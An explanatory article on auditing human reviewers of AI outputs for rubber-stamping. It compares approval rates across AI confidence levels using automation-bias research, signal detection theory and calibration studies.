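# Approval-Rate Audits for Detecting Rubber-Stamping in Human Review of AI Outputs

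## What rubber-stamping is and why an overall approval rate cannot show it

An approval-rate audit checks the people who review an AI system's outputs. Many organisations require a person to sign off each AI output before it takes effect. For example, a model proposes a credit rating and a credit officer confirms or changes it, or a recruitment tool scores a job applicant and a hiring manager decides whether to reject them. The sign-off is meant to stop the AI's mistakes, but it can't if the reviewer would approve any output. The audit looks for signs of this in past decisions by comparing approval rates for outputs with low confidence scores, which are more likely to be wrong, with those for outputs with high scores.

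### What the log records

In the usual arrangement, an AI system produces an output, such as a diagnosis, a fraud flag or a recommendation to refuse a claim, and a reviewer either accepts it unchanged or overrides it by rejecting it or materially changing it. The software logs the reviewer's click. The approval rate is the share of outputs the reviewer accepts unchanged, and the override rate is the remaining share. Approval means agreeing with the AI, whatever it proposed, so a hiring manager who confirms an AI's rejection of a candidate has approved an output.

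Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without a judgment that could have led to rejection. It cannot be identified from review time alone. An experienced reviewer may need only four seconds to tell whether an output is right or wrong, while another may spend five minutes tidying the wording without asking whether the conclusion holds. The reviewer's judgment has to be independent, meaning that it is based on the case itself and can differ from the AI's answer and confidence score. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes a doctor with this independence as one who forms hypotheses before consulting the system, treats its output as one piece of evidence, and checks any disagreement instead of deferring.

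*Meaningful human involvement*, a report on automated recruitment by the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a manager who receives candidates whom a tool has scored red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but studies the greens, opens some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as rubber-stamped, and UK law treats such decisions as solely automated. The manager judged some outputs properly and rubber-stamped others in the same hiring round, so an audit that sorts reviewers into good and bad may miss the pattern.

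A high approval rate can also have legitimate causes, such as justified trust. A reviewer who has checked several hundred outputs against the source documents and found nearly all of them right has good reason to check the next one more briefly. That reviewer still looks at each output and would stop at a visible error. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* draws on earlier research to argue that appropriate reliance depends on knowing a system's capabilities and limits, not simply on trusting it more.

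An organisation may also choose light review deliberately, deciding that small refunds or routine letters do not merit a careful reading and having staff skim them for gross errors or check one in twenty. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, accepts lighter oversight where the risk to people is lower. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends setting levels of oversight according to the stakes, with a person in control of each decision above a set value or where the people affected are vulnerable. Light review becomes a problem when the organisation tells customers or a regulator that a person judged every item.

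All of these look alike in the log. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, points out that a record of accept and reject decisions alone gives no evidence that the reviewer could tell good outputs from bad. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), on measuring how companies use AI, adds that an instrument must distinguish ratification from bypass before it can distinguish well-founded trust from rubber-stamping. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found that these policies agree in rejecting rubber-stamping but offer no standard for deciding whether a particular form of oversight is meaningful.

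### Automation bias

Reviewers who are neither lazy nor cynical can still end up approving everything because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. The idea comes from human-factors research on aviation. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) used the term in its subtitle, at a time when cockpit computers were taking over route planning and fault diagnosis. *Automation Bias*, a later study of airline-style cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It distinguished omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, from commission errors, where a person follows a wrong instruction. Approving a wrong output is a commission error. An audit of approvals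 will not find omission errors, because when the machine gives no warning, there is nothing to approve.

An experiment for NASA shows how strong the tendency to follow an automated aid can be. Skitka, in *Automation*, had 80 students fly simulated flights, half of them with an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. Six times the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. On average the students followed 3.92 of the six. Only one student followed none, and 23.1% followed all six. The students obeyed most of these wrong instructions even though they underrated the aid, estimating that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%.

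These participants were undergraduates using a joystick, but a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices. The review, which Tan (2026) summarises in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, also found that training alone did not prevent the bias.

### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose an AI system is right 98% of the time. A perfect reviewer, who approves every correct output and overrides every wrong one, would approve 98% of outputs on average, only two percentage points fewer than a reviewer who approves everything without looking. Even that difference can disappear by chance. A batch of 100 outputs has about a 13% chance of containing no errors, in which case both reviewers would approve all 100.

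Now suppose the system is right 60 times in 100. The perfect reviewer approves 60 outputs, and the one who never looks still approves 100. A small sample is enough to show this gap, because a perfect reviewer would approve ten such outputs in a row only about six times in a thousand.

A reviewer who rejects at random, about as often as the AI is wrong, exposes a further weakness in the overall rate:

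| Reviewer | AI right 98 in 100: approved | Wrong outputs let through | AI right 60 in 100: approved | Wrong outputs let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 98 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Never looks | 100 | 2 | 100 | 40 |
| Rejects at random | 98 | about 2 | 60 | 24 |

The random reviewer has the same approval rate as the perfect one in both cases and is nearly useless in both. To tell them apart, an auditor needs to know which outputs were wrong. This requires a reference answer, the best available determination of the right output, made independently of the reviewer. With these answers, the auditor can calculate the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects) and the false rejection rate (the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects). For the 60-in-100 system, the perfect reviewer has a catch rate of 100% and a false rejection rate of zero, while the random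 reviewer has a rate of 40% on both measures.

Skitka's results show the same problem with real people. The aid gave 94 instructions, 88 right and 6 wrong, so a student who followed only the right ones would have complied 93.6% of the time. The average student followed about 83 of the right instructions and about 4 of the wrong ones, a compliance rate of 92.5%. By that measure, the average student looks slightly more sceptical than a perfect one, yet students caught only about 35% of the wrong instructions. The few right instructions they didn't follow were probably slips and missed events, not considered refusals. Students with the aid also handled more events correctly than those without it (88.67 of 100 against 83.68), so a manager watching overall performance would not have seen the problem either.

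Research on how people use AI advice often measures the agreement fraction, which is how often people go along with the AI. This measure has the same limit. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures used in this research, notes that the agreement fraction does not capture whether going along was appropriate. Studies that assess this measure over-reliance on wrong advice and under-reliance on correct advice separately. The reason, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), is that appropriate reliance means both using the advice when it helps and refusing it when it does not, and a person can do well at one and badly at the other. The catch rate and the false rejection rate are the same two measures applied to a reviewer.

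### Why more overrides do not mean better review

An override rate can be too high as well as too low, depending on how often the model is wrong. Credit experts at banks routinely override the ratings that statistical models propose, and the international Basel rules require banks to monitor this. In *Bounds for rating override rates*, Tasche (2012) asked what would count as a "high" rate, 10% or 40%. If experts overrode exactly the wrong ratings, the override rate would equal the share of ratings that are wrong, which Tasche calls the natural override rate. It depends on how well the model separates borrowers who will default from those who will not, measured on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). Under simple assumptions, a model that scores 0.9 has a natural rate of about 12%, and one that scores 0.5 has a rate of about 32%. An override rate of 20% would therefore be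 too high for the first model and too low for the second.

Even with this benchmark, the override rate is ambiguous. If overrides exceed the natural rate, either the experts are overriding correct ratings or the model is worse than the bank believed. If they fall below it, either the experts are missing errors or the model is better than the bank believed. Tasche worries more about an excess because it always indicates a fault, while a shortfall may be good news. That makes sense for a bank afraid that staff will use overrides to hide risky borrowers, but someone looking for rubber-stamping has to worry about a shortfall. When one occurs, Tasche advises having internal audit confirm that experts are following procedure.

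Overrides can also be wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, then saw the AI's recommendation and gave a final diagnosis. An auditor would call the initial diagnosis a first read, because the reviewer recorded it before seeing the AI's answer. It differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. When the clinicians then accepted the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was right 95.9% of the time. When they rejected it, they were right in only 33 of 104 cases, so a hospital that rewarded these overrides as a sign of independent thought would have rewarded mistakes about two-thirds of the time. Professors of otology did somewhat better, but were still right in only 11 of their 26 rejections.

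People can also override by reflex. The best-known case is the pop-up warnings in hospital prescribing software. *Adoption Telemetry* cites a pooled override rate near 90% for clinical decision-support alerts, with individual studies ranging from 49% to 96%, but cautions that dismissing a pop-up is not quite the same as reversing a decision that an AI has proposed. A doctor who dismisses nine warnings in ten may be sensibly ignoring a bad warning system or may have stopped reading, and the rate is consistent with both. Medical researchers therefore separately measure whether overrides are appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) set out to do this across the published studies. Judging appropriateness is laborious. For *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*,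 a researcher went through the patient records behind 300 overridden warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys, an attending physician reviewed each case again, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements.

A persistently high override rate may be better evidence about the AI than about the reviewers. The EDPS considers that a system needing frequent human intervention to work correctly has a design deficiency and should not be in production until the deficiency is fixed.

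### The question the audit asks

Checking every output against a reference answer would largely show whether reviewers are rubber-stamping, but few organisations could afford to do it, and those that could would have little need of the AI. The approval-rate audit is a cheaper substitute. It uses the AI system's confidence scores, which estimate how likely each output is to be right, to find the part of the queue where errors should be common. In that part, as in the 60-in-100 case, a reviewer who judges the outputs should have a visibly different record from one who does not. The ICO's general guidance on AI, *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, already advises more human input into the final decision when the confidence score is lower.

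The audit tests whether reviewers approve a smaller share of outputs with low confidence scores than of outputs with high ones.

Suppose a queue holds 1,000 outputs, of which 900 have high confidence scores and are right 98% of the time, while 100 have low scores and are right 60% of the time. A perfect reviewer approves 882 of the first group and 60 of the second, or 942 in all. A colleague who overrides about 6% of outputs regardless of content also approves about 942, but approves about 94 of the low-scoring outputs instead of 60. The approval curve is the approval rate plotted or tabulated by confidence level. Here, it rises with confidence for the perfect reviewer and is flat for the colleague.

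The comparison assumes that the confidence score tracks accuracy. Scores are calibrated when they match the share of outputs that are correct, so about 60 in 100 outputs scored at 60% should be correct. The audit still works if scores run too high or too low across the board, as long as low-scoring outputs are wrong more often. If the scores are unrelated to accuracy, an excellent reviewer will produce a flat curve and look like a rubber-stamper.

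The audit also assumes that someone can link each decision to the score of the output reviewed. A dashboard that keeps only monthly totals of approvals and overrides does not allow this. When either assumption fails, an auditor can instead place an output known to be wrong, called a seeded error, in the review queue and see whether the reviewer catches it.

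## What approval rates should look like at each confidence level

A perfect reviewer's approval rate equals the AI's accuracy, but real reviewers miss some errors and reject some correct outputs. To calculate the expected approval rate at a given confidence level, an auditor therefore needs the AI's accuracy at that level (a) and the reviewer's catch rate (s) and false rejection rate (f).

### The approval formula

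Suppose that 60 of 100 low-confidence outputs are right and 40 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 5% of correct outputs will approve 57 of the 60. If the same reviewer catches 70% of wrong outputs, 12 of the 40 will get through. The expected approval rate is 57 plus 12 out of 100, or 69%. In symbols:

approval rate = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − s)

Here a(1 − f) is the share of outputs that are correct and that the reviewer approves, while (1 − a)(1 − s) is the share that are wrong and that the reviewer approves anyway. Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain a gives a more useful form:

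approval rate = (1 − s) + (s − f)a

If s and f are the same at every confidence level, the plot of approval rate against accuracy is a straight line. It runs from 1 − s, when the AI is always wrong and the reviewer approves only the errors they miss, to 1 − f, when the AI is always right. Its slope is s − f, so approval rises with accuracy only if the reviewer rejects wrong outputs more often than correct ones.

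The table applies the formula to an AI system that is right 60% of the time at low confidence, 80% at middle confidence and 95% at high confidence.

| Reviewer | Low (60% right) | Middle (80% right) | High (95% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (s = 1, f = 0) | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Careful (s = 0.70, f = 0.05) | 69% | 82% | 91.75% |
| Rejects 2% of everything (s = f = 0.02) | 98% | 98% | 98% |

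A careful but imperfect reviewer has a higher approval rate than a perfect one at low confidence, where errors are common and the reviewer misses some of them. At high confidence, the imperfect reviewer's rate is lower because there are few errors to miss and the reviewer mistakenly rejects some correct outputs.

The third reviewer's curve is flat because s − f is zero. A flat curve at any height means the reviewer rejects correct and wrong outputs equally often. A curve that falls as accuracy rises would mean the reviewer rejects correct outputs more often than wrong ones.

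The expected rise in approval also depends on how much the AI's accuracy varies between confidence levels. The careful reviewer's approval rate rises by 22.75 points between low and high confidence, which is the slope of 0.65 multiplied by the 35-point difference in accuracy. If the AI were right 94% of the time at its least confident and 99% at its most confident, the same reviewer's approval rate would rise by only 3.25 points. An auditor should therefore calculate the expected rise before calling a curve flat.

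In principle, an auditor could recover both rates from two points on the line. Approval rates of 69% and 91.75% give a slope of 0.65 and an intercept of 0.30, which implies a catch rate of 70%. But this requires extending the line from 60% accuracy down to zero, and it assumes that s and f are constant, which they may not be if reviewers look harder at outputs marked as doubtful.

A cruder calculation avoids that assumption. A reviewer can catch at most one error per override, so the catch rate at any confidence level is at most the override rate divided by the share of outputs that are wrong. At low confidence, the reviewer who rejects 2% of everything caught at most 2 of the 40 errors, or 5%. For the careful reviewer, who overrides 31 outputs, the limit is 31 of 40, or 77.5%, not far above the true catch rate of 70%.

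### Why a fixed override target fails

Some vendors offer a simpler benchmark. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to healthcare organisations, says an override rate below 5% "could indicate automation bias". A table on the same page limits the warning to complex tasks, but neither version includes the AI's error rate.

The expected override rate is af + (1 − a)s, where a is the AI system's accuracy, f is the share of correct outputs the reviewer rejects, and s is the share of errors the reviewer catches. The rate therefore depends on the system's accuracy as much as on the reviewer. If override rates below 5% set off an alarm, a perfect reviewer sets it off when the system is right 98% of the time, because only 2% of outputs need overriding. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors and rejects 1% of correct outputs also sets it off once the system's accuracy passes about 95.5%. But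 a reviewer who overrides 6% of outputs from a system that is wrong 40% of the time passes the test, despite catching at most 15% of the errors.

The 5% figure makes sense for some systems. On the same page, Censinet states that AI recommendations in high-stakes settings can have an error rate of 10–20%. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, an override rate below 5% means that reviewers are catching less than half of the errors. If 20% are wrong, they are catching less than a quarter. Either would be a good reason to investigate, but that reason depends on the error rate, so the threshold should change with it.

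Reviewers can also meet a target without checking any outputs. If they know that management expects at least 5% overrides, they can reject one output in twenty at random, which produces an approval rate of about 95% at every confidence level and catches only about one error in twenty. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading correction rates alongside the reasons for rejection and a review of individual cases.

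The AI's measured error rate is a better benchmark for the override rate, as in Tasche's natural override rate for banks. If reviewers override nothing in a set of outputs large enough to include errors, they have caught none of those errors. A reviewer who rejects at random can match the overall error rate, so an auditor should compare the two rates at each confidence level. To match the error rate at every level, a random rejecter would have to reject more often where the AI is less accurate.

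The accuracy figure in the formula must be the measured share of correct outputs at each confidence level, not the confidence score itself. If the scores are consistently too low, using them makes the expected approval rates too low as well, although approval should still rise with confidence. Suppose that outputs scored at 60% are right 85% of the time. The careful reviewer should approve about 85% of them. An auditor who put 0.60 into the formula would expect 69% and wrongly conclude that the reviewer was 16 points too lenient.

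The accuracy measurement also has to come from the period under audit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system. They learned beforehand that it had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers then lowered its accuracy in stages from 90% to zero. An auditor using the validation figure would expect a perfect reviewer to approve 96% of outputs throughout, but in the last stage a perfect reviewer would have approved none. Participants were right 58% of the time in that stage. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong, they must have approved about 42% of its outputs.

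### Ability to tell and willingness to reject

Although s and f are separate numbers in the formula, a reviewer usually cannot change one without changing the other. A reviewer who becomes stricter will catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs. Signal detection theory describes how s and f are linked.

Applied to review, the theory supposes that each output strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors look fine and some correct outputs look odd. The reviewer rejects anything more suspicious than a certain threshold, known as the criterion. Two numbers then describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average wrong output and the average correct one, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint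 between those averages. Assuming that both groups follow normal curves with the same spread:

d′ = z(s) − z(f)

c = −½[z(s) + z(f)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A positive c means a reluctance to reject. The careful reviewer has a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of about 0.6, while the reviewer who rejects 2% of everything has a d′ of 0 and a c of about 2.1.

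Small samples need an adjustment, because z is infinite for a rate of 0% or 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), the theory paper for a commercial test of how well people work with AI, uses the standard one, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the total. A reviewer who caught four out of four errors would then score 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed this framework for studying human oversight. They argue that oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors, and that researchers should separate how well people detect errors from how readily they report them. They count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, so someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can measure detection. The approval formula requires the same choice. If a hiring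 tool's ranking is accurate by one standard and unfair by another, the value of *a* changes with the standard, and so does the approval rate an auditor should expect.

Separating the two quantities also shows a limitation of the slope. The entry on signal detection theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two people taking a memory test. One recognises 84% of the faces they have seen before but also mistakes 16% of new faces for ones they have seen. The other's rates are 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of 2, and they differ only in how willing they are to say yes. If saying yes meant rejecting an output, they would have the approval rates in the first two rows below. The third row adds a reviewer with the same ability who rejects only the most blatant errors.

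| Reviewer (d′ = 2 in every case) | s | f | Slope | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 0.68 | 57% | 70% | 81% |
| Quick to reject | 98% | 50% | 0.48 | 31% | 40% | 48% |
| Slow to reject | 16% | 0.1% | 0.16 | 94% | 97% | 99% |

All three can tell right from wrong equally well, yet their slopes range from 0.68 to 0.16. Memory researchers call the slope, s − f, corrected recognition, and according to the encyclopedia entry it mixes ability with willingness. A shallow curve near the top of the scale may therefore come from a capable reviewer who rejects outputs only when very sure they are wrong, perhaps because the organisation asked for light review. Such a reviewer still lets through 84% of the errors, so the curve is a reasonable indication of how much protection the review provides, even if it is a poor measure of the reviewer's skill.

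The catch rate on its own has the same weakness. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, discuss the well-known finding that people watching for rare events detect fewer of them over time. Researchers have often attributed this to failing attention, but people would also detect fewer events if they became more reluctant to respond. False alarms can separate the two explanations, since they rise when sensitivity falls and drop when people become more reluctant. Suppose the careful reviewer's catch rate falls from 70% to 50% over a long shift. If the reviewer has only become more reluctant to reject, the false-alarm rate f should fall from 5% to about 1.5%, and approval at high confidence should rise from 92% to 96%. If the reviewer has become worse at telling right from wrong, and f has risen to 8%, approval at high confidence should fall to about 90%. Skinner and Giesbrecht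 caution that the method fails when there are hardly any false alarms at the start, because they then have no room to fall.

Reviewers can also become stricter without getting better. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five AI models as reviewers of another assistant's restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The models saw the same evidence each time, with a shorter or longer account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work. On average, they caught at least 99% of the errors regardless of the account's length. But the longer accounts raised the most susceptible model's false rejection rate from 58% to 96%. If that model caught every error, its slope would have dropped from 0.42 to 0.04, leaving a nearly flat curve with almost no approvals. The two most advanced models hardly changed. The arithmetic would be the same for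 a human reviewer who began to reject everything.

An interface can shift people's thresholds, meaning how much evidence they need before making a judgement, without affecting their overall accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Participants who received its recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present than those working alone, but the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity. People who knew more about the task did better, but their thresholds shifted just as much. The result does not translate directly into approval rates, because the experiment measured the threshold for seeing a theme rather than for rejecting the AI's answer. But it shows that an organisation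 tracking only accuracy could miss a change in how its staff decide.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People's own answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. In those cases, they rejected the AI's advice 80% of the time when it was wrong and 66% of the time when it was right. They were far from rubber-stamping, but whether the advice was correct made little difference to whether they accepted it.

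Those percentages leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. If people kept their answer in all those cases, as Berger and colleagues assume, the averages imply a catch rate of roughly 45% and a false rejection rate of roughly 18% across all outputs. The slope would then be about 0.27, so approval would rise by only nine or ten points between 60% and 95% accuracy. This is a rough figure from very different tasks, but it suggests that an auditor should not expect every honest reviewer to match the careful reviewer's 23 points.

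### When one mistake costs more than the other

At a given level of ability, a reviewer can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms, so the reviewer's threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, describe the best threshold as the one with the highest expected value, after weighing each possible outcome by its probability and its harm or benefit.

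*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the corresponding rule for checking AI-assisted work. The reviewer should reject an output if its appearance is more typical of wrong outputs than of correct ones by at least this factor:

threshold = a/(1 − a) × (cost of rejecting a correct output ÷ cost of approving a wrong one)

The cost of each mistake includes the lost benefit of the right decision. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 1.5 at 60% accuracy, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%, so even an ideal reviewer would want stronger evidence before rejecting a high-confidence output. The next table applies the rule to a reviewer who has the same d′ as the careful reviewer, about 2.2, and checks 100 middle-confidence outputs, 80 of which are right.

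| Relative cost | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Approval rate | Wrong outputs approved | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a wrong output costs 10 times as much | 93% | 25% | 61% | about 1 | about 20 |
| Equal | 67% | 4% | 83% | about 7 | about 3 |
| Rejecting a correct output costs 10 times as much | 27% | 0.3% | 94% | about 15 | fewer than 1 |

The same reviewer should approve anywhere from 61% to 94% of the same outputs, depending on the stakes. The top row might suit a doctor checking scans that an AI system has marked clear, where a missed tumour is far worse than a second look. The bottom row might suit a clerk checking how software has categorised small expenses, where every override means an hour of rework. By this reasoning, over-reliance means using a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes.

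Reviewers should also approve more when they are much worse at the task than the AI. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 87% of the time, while people working alone were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance. The participants would have done better by taking more of the AI's advice. If wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting are equally bad, a reviewer who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones does best by approving everything from a system that is usually right. The approval curve is then flat for a sensible reason, but the review catches no errors.

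When one kind of error matters more than the other, the approval curve of a reviewer with some ability can be higher, lower or flatter, but s stays above f unless the reviewer approves or rejects everything. Even with the rates in the bottom row of the table, approval would rise by about nine points between low and high confidence. High stakes for false rejections can therefore explain a shallow curve, but not a completely flat one across levels where accuracy differs widely.

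Lynn and colleagues also note that people in experiments do not easily adjust their thresholds to how serious each kind of mistake is, so an organisation cannot assume that its reviewers have found the right balance. It should decide how to weigh wrong approvals against wrong rejections before anyone looks at the approval rates. Otherwise, people could defend almost any rate afterwards by choosing a weighting that fits it.

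## Preparing the data: decisions, confidence scores and correct answers

An audit needs the reviewer's decision on each output, the AI system's confidence score and, for at least a sample, a reference answer. Logs rarely provide any of this ready to use, and how the auditor prepares it can change the approval rate by ten percentage points or more.

### What counts as an approval

Some log entries are neither clear approvals nor clear overrides.

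A workable rule is to classify a reviewer's edit by whether it changes what happens to the person or the case. If the decision, the amount and the stated reasons all stay the same, as when a reviewer corrects a misspelt street name in a draft letter, the edit is trivial and the output counts as approved. Any other edit is an override. Software can't apply this rule by counting changed characters, because a one-character edit, such as an extra zero in a drug dose, can have a large effect. The log therefore has to keep both the AI's version and the final one.

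Partial acceptance is harder to classify. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians chose treatments for four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For three of the patients, an AI system recommended doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The clinicians' choices fully matched the recommendation about 42% of the time. A yes/no record would count the other 58% as overrides, including any partial acceptances.

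The clinicians also thought aloud, and the recordings show that half of them judged parts of the recommendations separately. In 14 of their 36 decisions with the AI, these 12 clinicians agreed with it about fluids or about vasopressors, but not both. One had no real objection to a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours. A yes/no record would not distinguish that clinician from one who ignored the advice completely.

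A coarse record can also hide disagreement. The study let clinicians choose only whether to increase, decrease or not change each treatment. A clinician who agreed to give more fluid but thought the AI's dose was far too small would still have counted as a match, and one compared a recommended dose to "sprinkling water on her". The researchers deliberately chose cases where the AI's advice differed from usual practice, so the 42% is not a typical approval rate. To capture such disagreement, the log for any output with several parts should record each part separately, with its amount and timing. The output counts as approved only if the reviewer accepts every part, and the auditor can also calculate an approval rate for each part.

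Some systems put an output into effect if nobody responds within a set time. These outputs belong in a separate category from approvals because no reviewer accepted them. The auditor should still report how many there were, since they took effect without review. When a reviewer selects 200 outputs and approves them with one click, they count as approvals because a person accepted them. The log should mark them as a batch so that the auditor can calculate the curve with and without them.

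Suppose that, of 100 low-confidence outputs, a reviewer accepts 45 unchanged, corrects the spelling in 5, overrides 20 and lets 30 time out. If spelling corrections count as approvals and time-outs are excluded, the approval rate is 50 out of 70, or 71%. Counting the time-outs as approvals would raise it to 80%, while counting the spelling corrections as overrides would lower it to 64%. The careful reviewer in the previous section approved 69% at low confidence, so this reviewer could look more lenient or stricter depending on the definitions. The auditor should choose the definitions before seeing any approval rates.

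### Where the confidence score comes from

Several different calculations go by the name of confidence, and the auditor has to find out which one produced the number in the log.

A classifier, which sorts cases into fixed categories, usually gives each category a probability. Its confidence is the probability of the category it chose. If a fraud model gives a payment a 5% chance of being fraudulent and clears it, its confidence is 95%. An auditor who treated the raw fraud probability as confidence would rank the cleared payments in reverse order. Some interfaces also rescale confidence before displaying it. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had high-school students read knee X-rays with an AI system that did this. Its displayed score ran from 0%, when the two possible answers each had a probability of 50%, to 100%, when one answer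 had a probability of 100%, so a displayed 60% meant a probability of 80%.

Many commercial products don't reveal a probability. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) worked around this for software that detects brain bleeds on scans. They trained five other models to do the same job and used the share whose answers matched the product's as its confidence score.

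This works only as far as the models make different mistakes. In *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services*, Yorke (2026) had eight set-ups of one language model, GPT-4o, sort parliamentary questions by topic. All eight agreed on 908 questions, but on 191 of these they disagreed with the human coders. Fang and colleagues used models with different designs, which should help, but the remaining failures were typically on scans that radiologists also find difficult.

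A language model's confidence score can be either the probability it assigned to the words of its answer, which some providers don't make available, or the confidence it states when prompted for a number. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), small open models' stated confidence on a hard multiple-choice test averaged 25 to 60 points above the probability they assigned to the same answers. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that the two scores were about equally well calibrated on English exam questions, but that stated confidence was clearly worse in African languages. An auditor should therefore check a score separately for each large group of cases.

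### Checking the score against accuracy

The check needs a sample of outputs with reference answers. The auditor groups the outputs by confidence score and calculates the share of each group that was correct. The next table shows this calculation for results from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), in which AI models answered 41 questions, three times each, from a folder of mostly irrelevant financial documents.

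| Stated confidence | Fable 5: answers | Fable 5: right | GPT-5.6 Sol: answers | GPT-5.6 Sol: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 6 | 17% | 0 | – |
| 60–79 | 5 | 100% | 2 | 0% |
| 80–89 | 26 | 65% | 3 | 33% |
| 90–100 | 81 | 89% | 118 | 81% |

Some of these groups are too small to interpret, such as the one with only five answers, all correct. Merging all the groups below 90 gives Fable 5 a low-confidence group of 37 answers, of which 62% were correct, compared with 89% in the top group. That difference is large enough for an audit, since the careful reviewer's approval rate should rise by about 17 points from the low-confidence group to the top group.

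GPT-5.6 Sol's scores are of little use for an audit because only five of its 123 answers fall below 90. The scores were also too high, averaging about 98% in the top group, where 81% of answers were right. Overconfident scores can still work in an audit, but good calibration alone is not enough. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence. If the model is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a score of 80%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

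The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well confidence scores separate right outputs from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested language models on document work in financial services and set an AUC of 0.70 as the minimum for a usable score. The average AUC on summaries of long documents was 0.52.

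A language model's stated confidence is much more reliable on some tasks than on others. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy at telling real portraits from AI-generated ones. On Sánchez's documents, the model's highest confidence scores were 17 points too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had the Ultra version choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled about 10% of the conjectures.

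*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found the same dependence in five models built to return a verdict with a probability. The choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and the choice of model only 15%. The paper also tested the general-purpose GPT-6 Sol, which reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts. Those verdicts included 69% of its errors.

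A more accurate model does not necessarily give better confidence scores. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option questions and measured the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result. The most accurate model did not have the smallest gap, and five models did worse than they would have by guessing every answer and stating 25% confidence.

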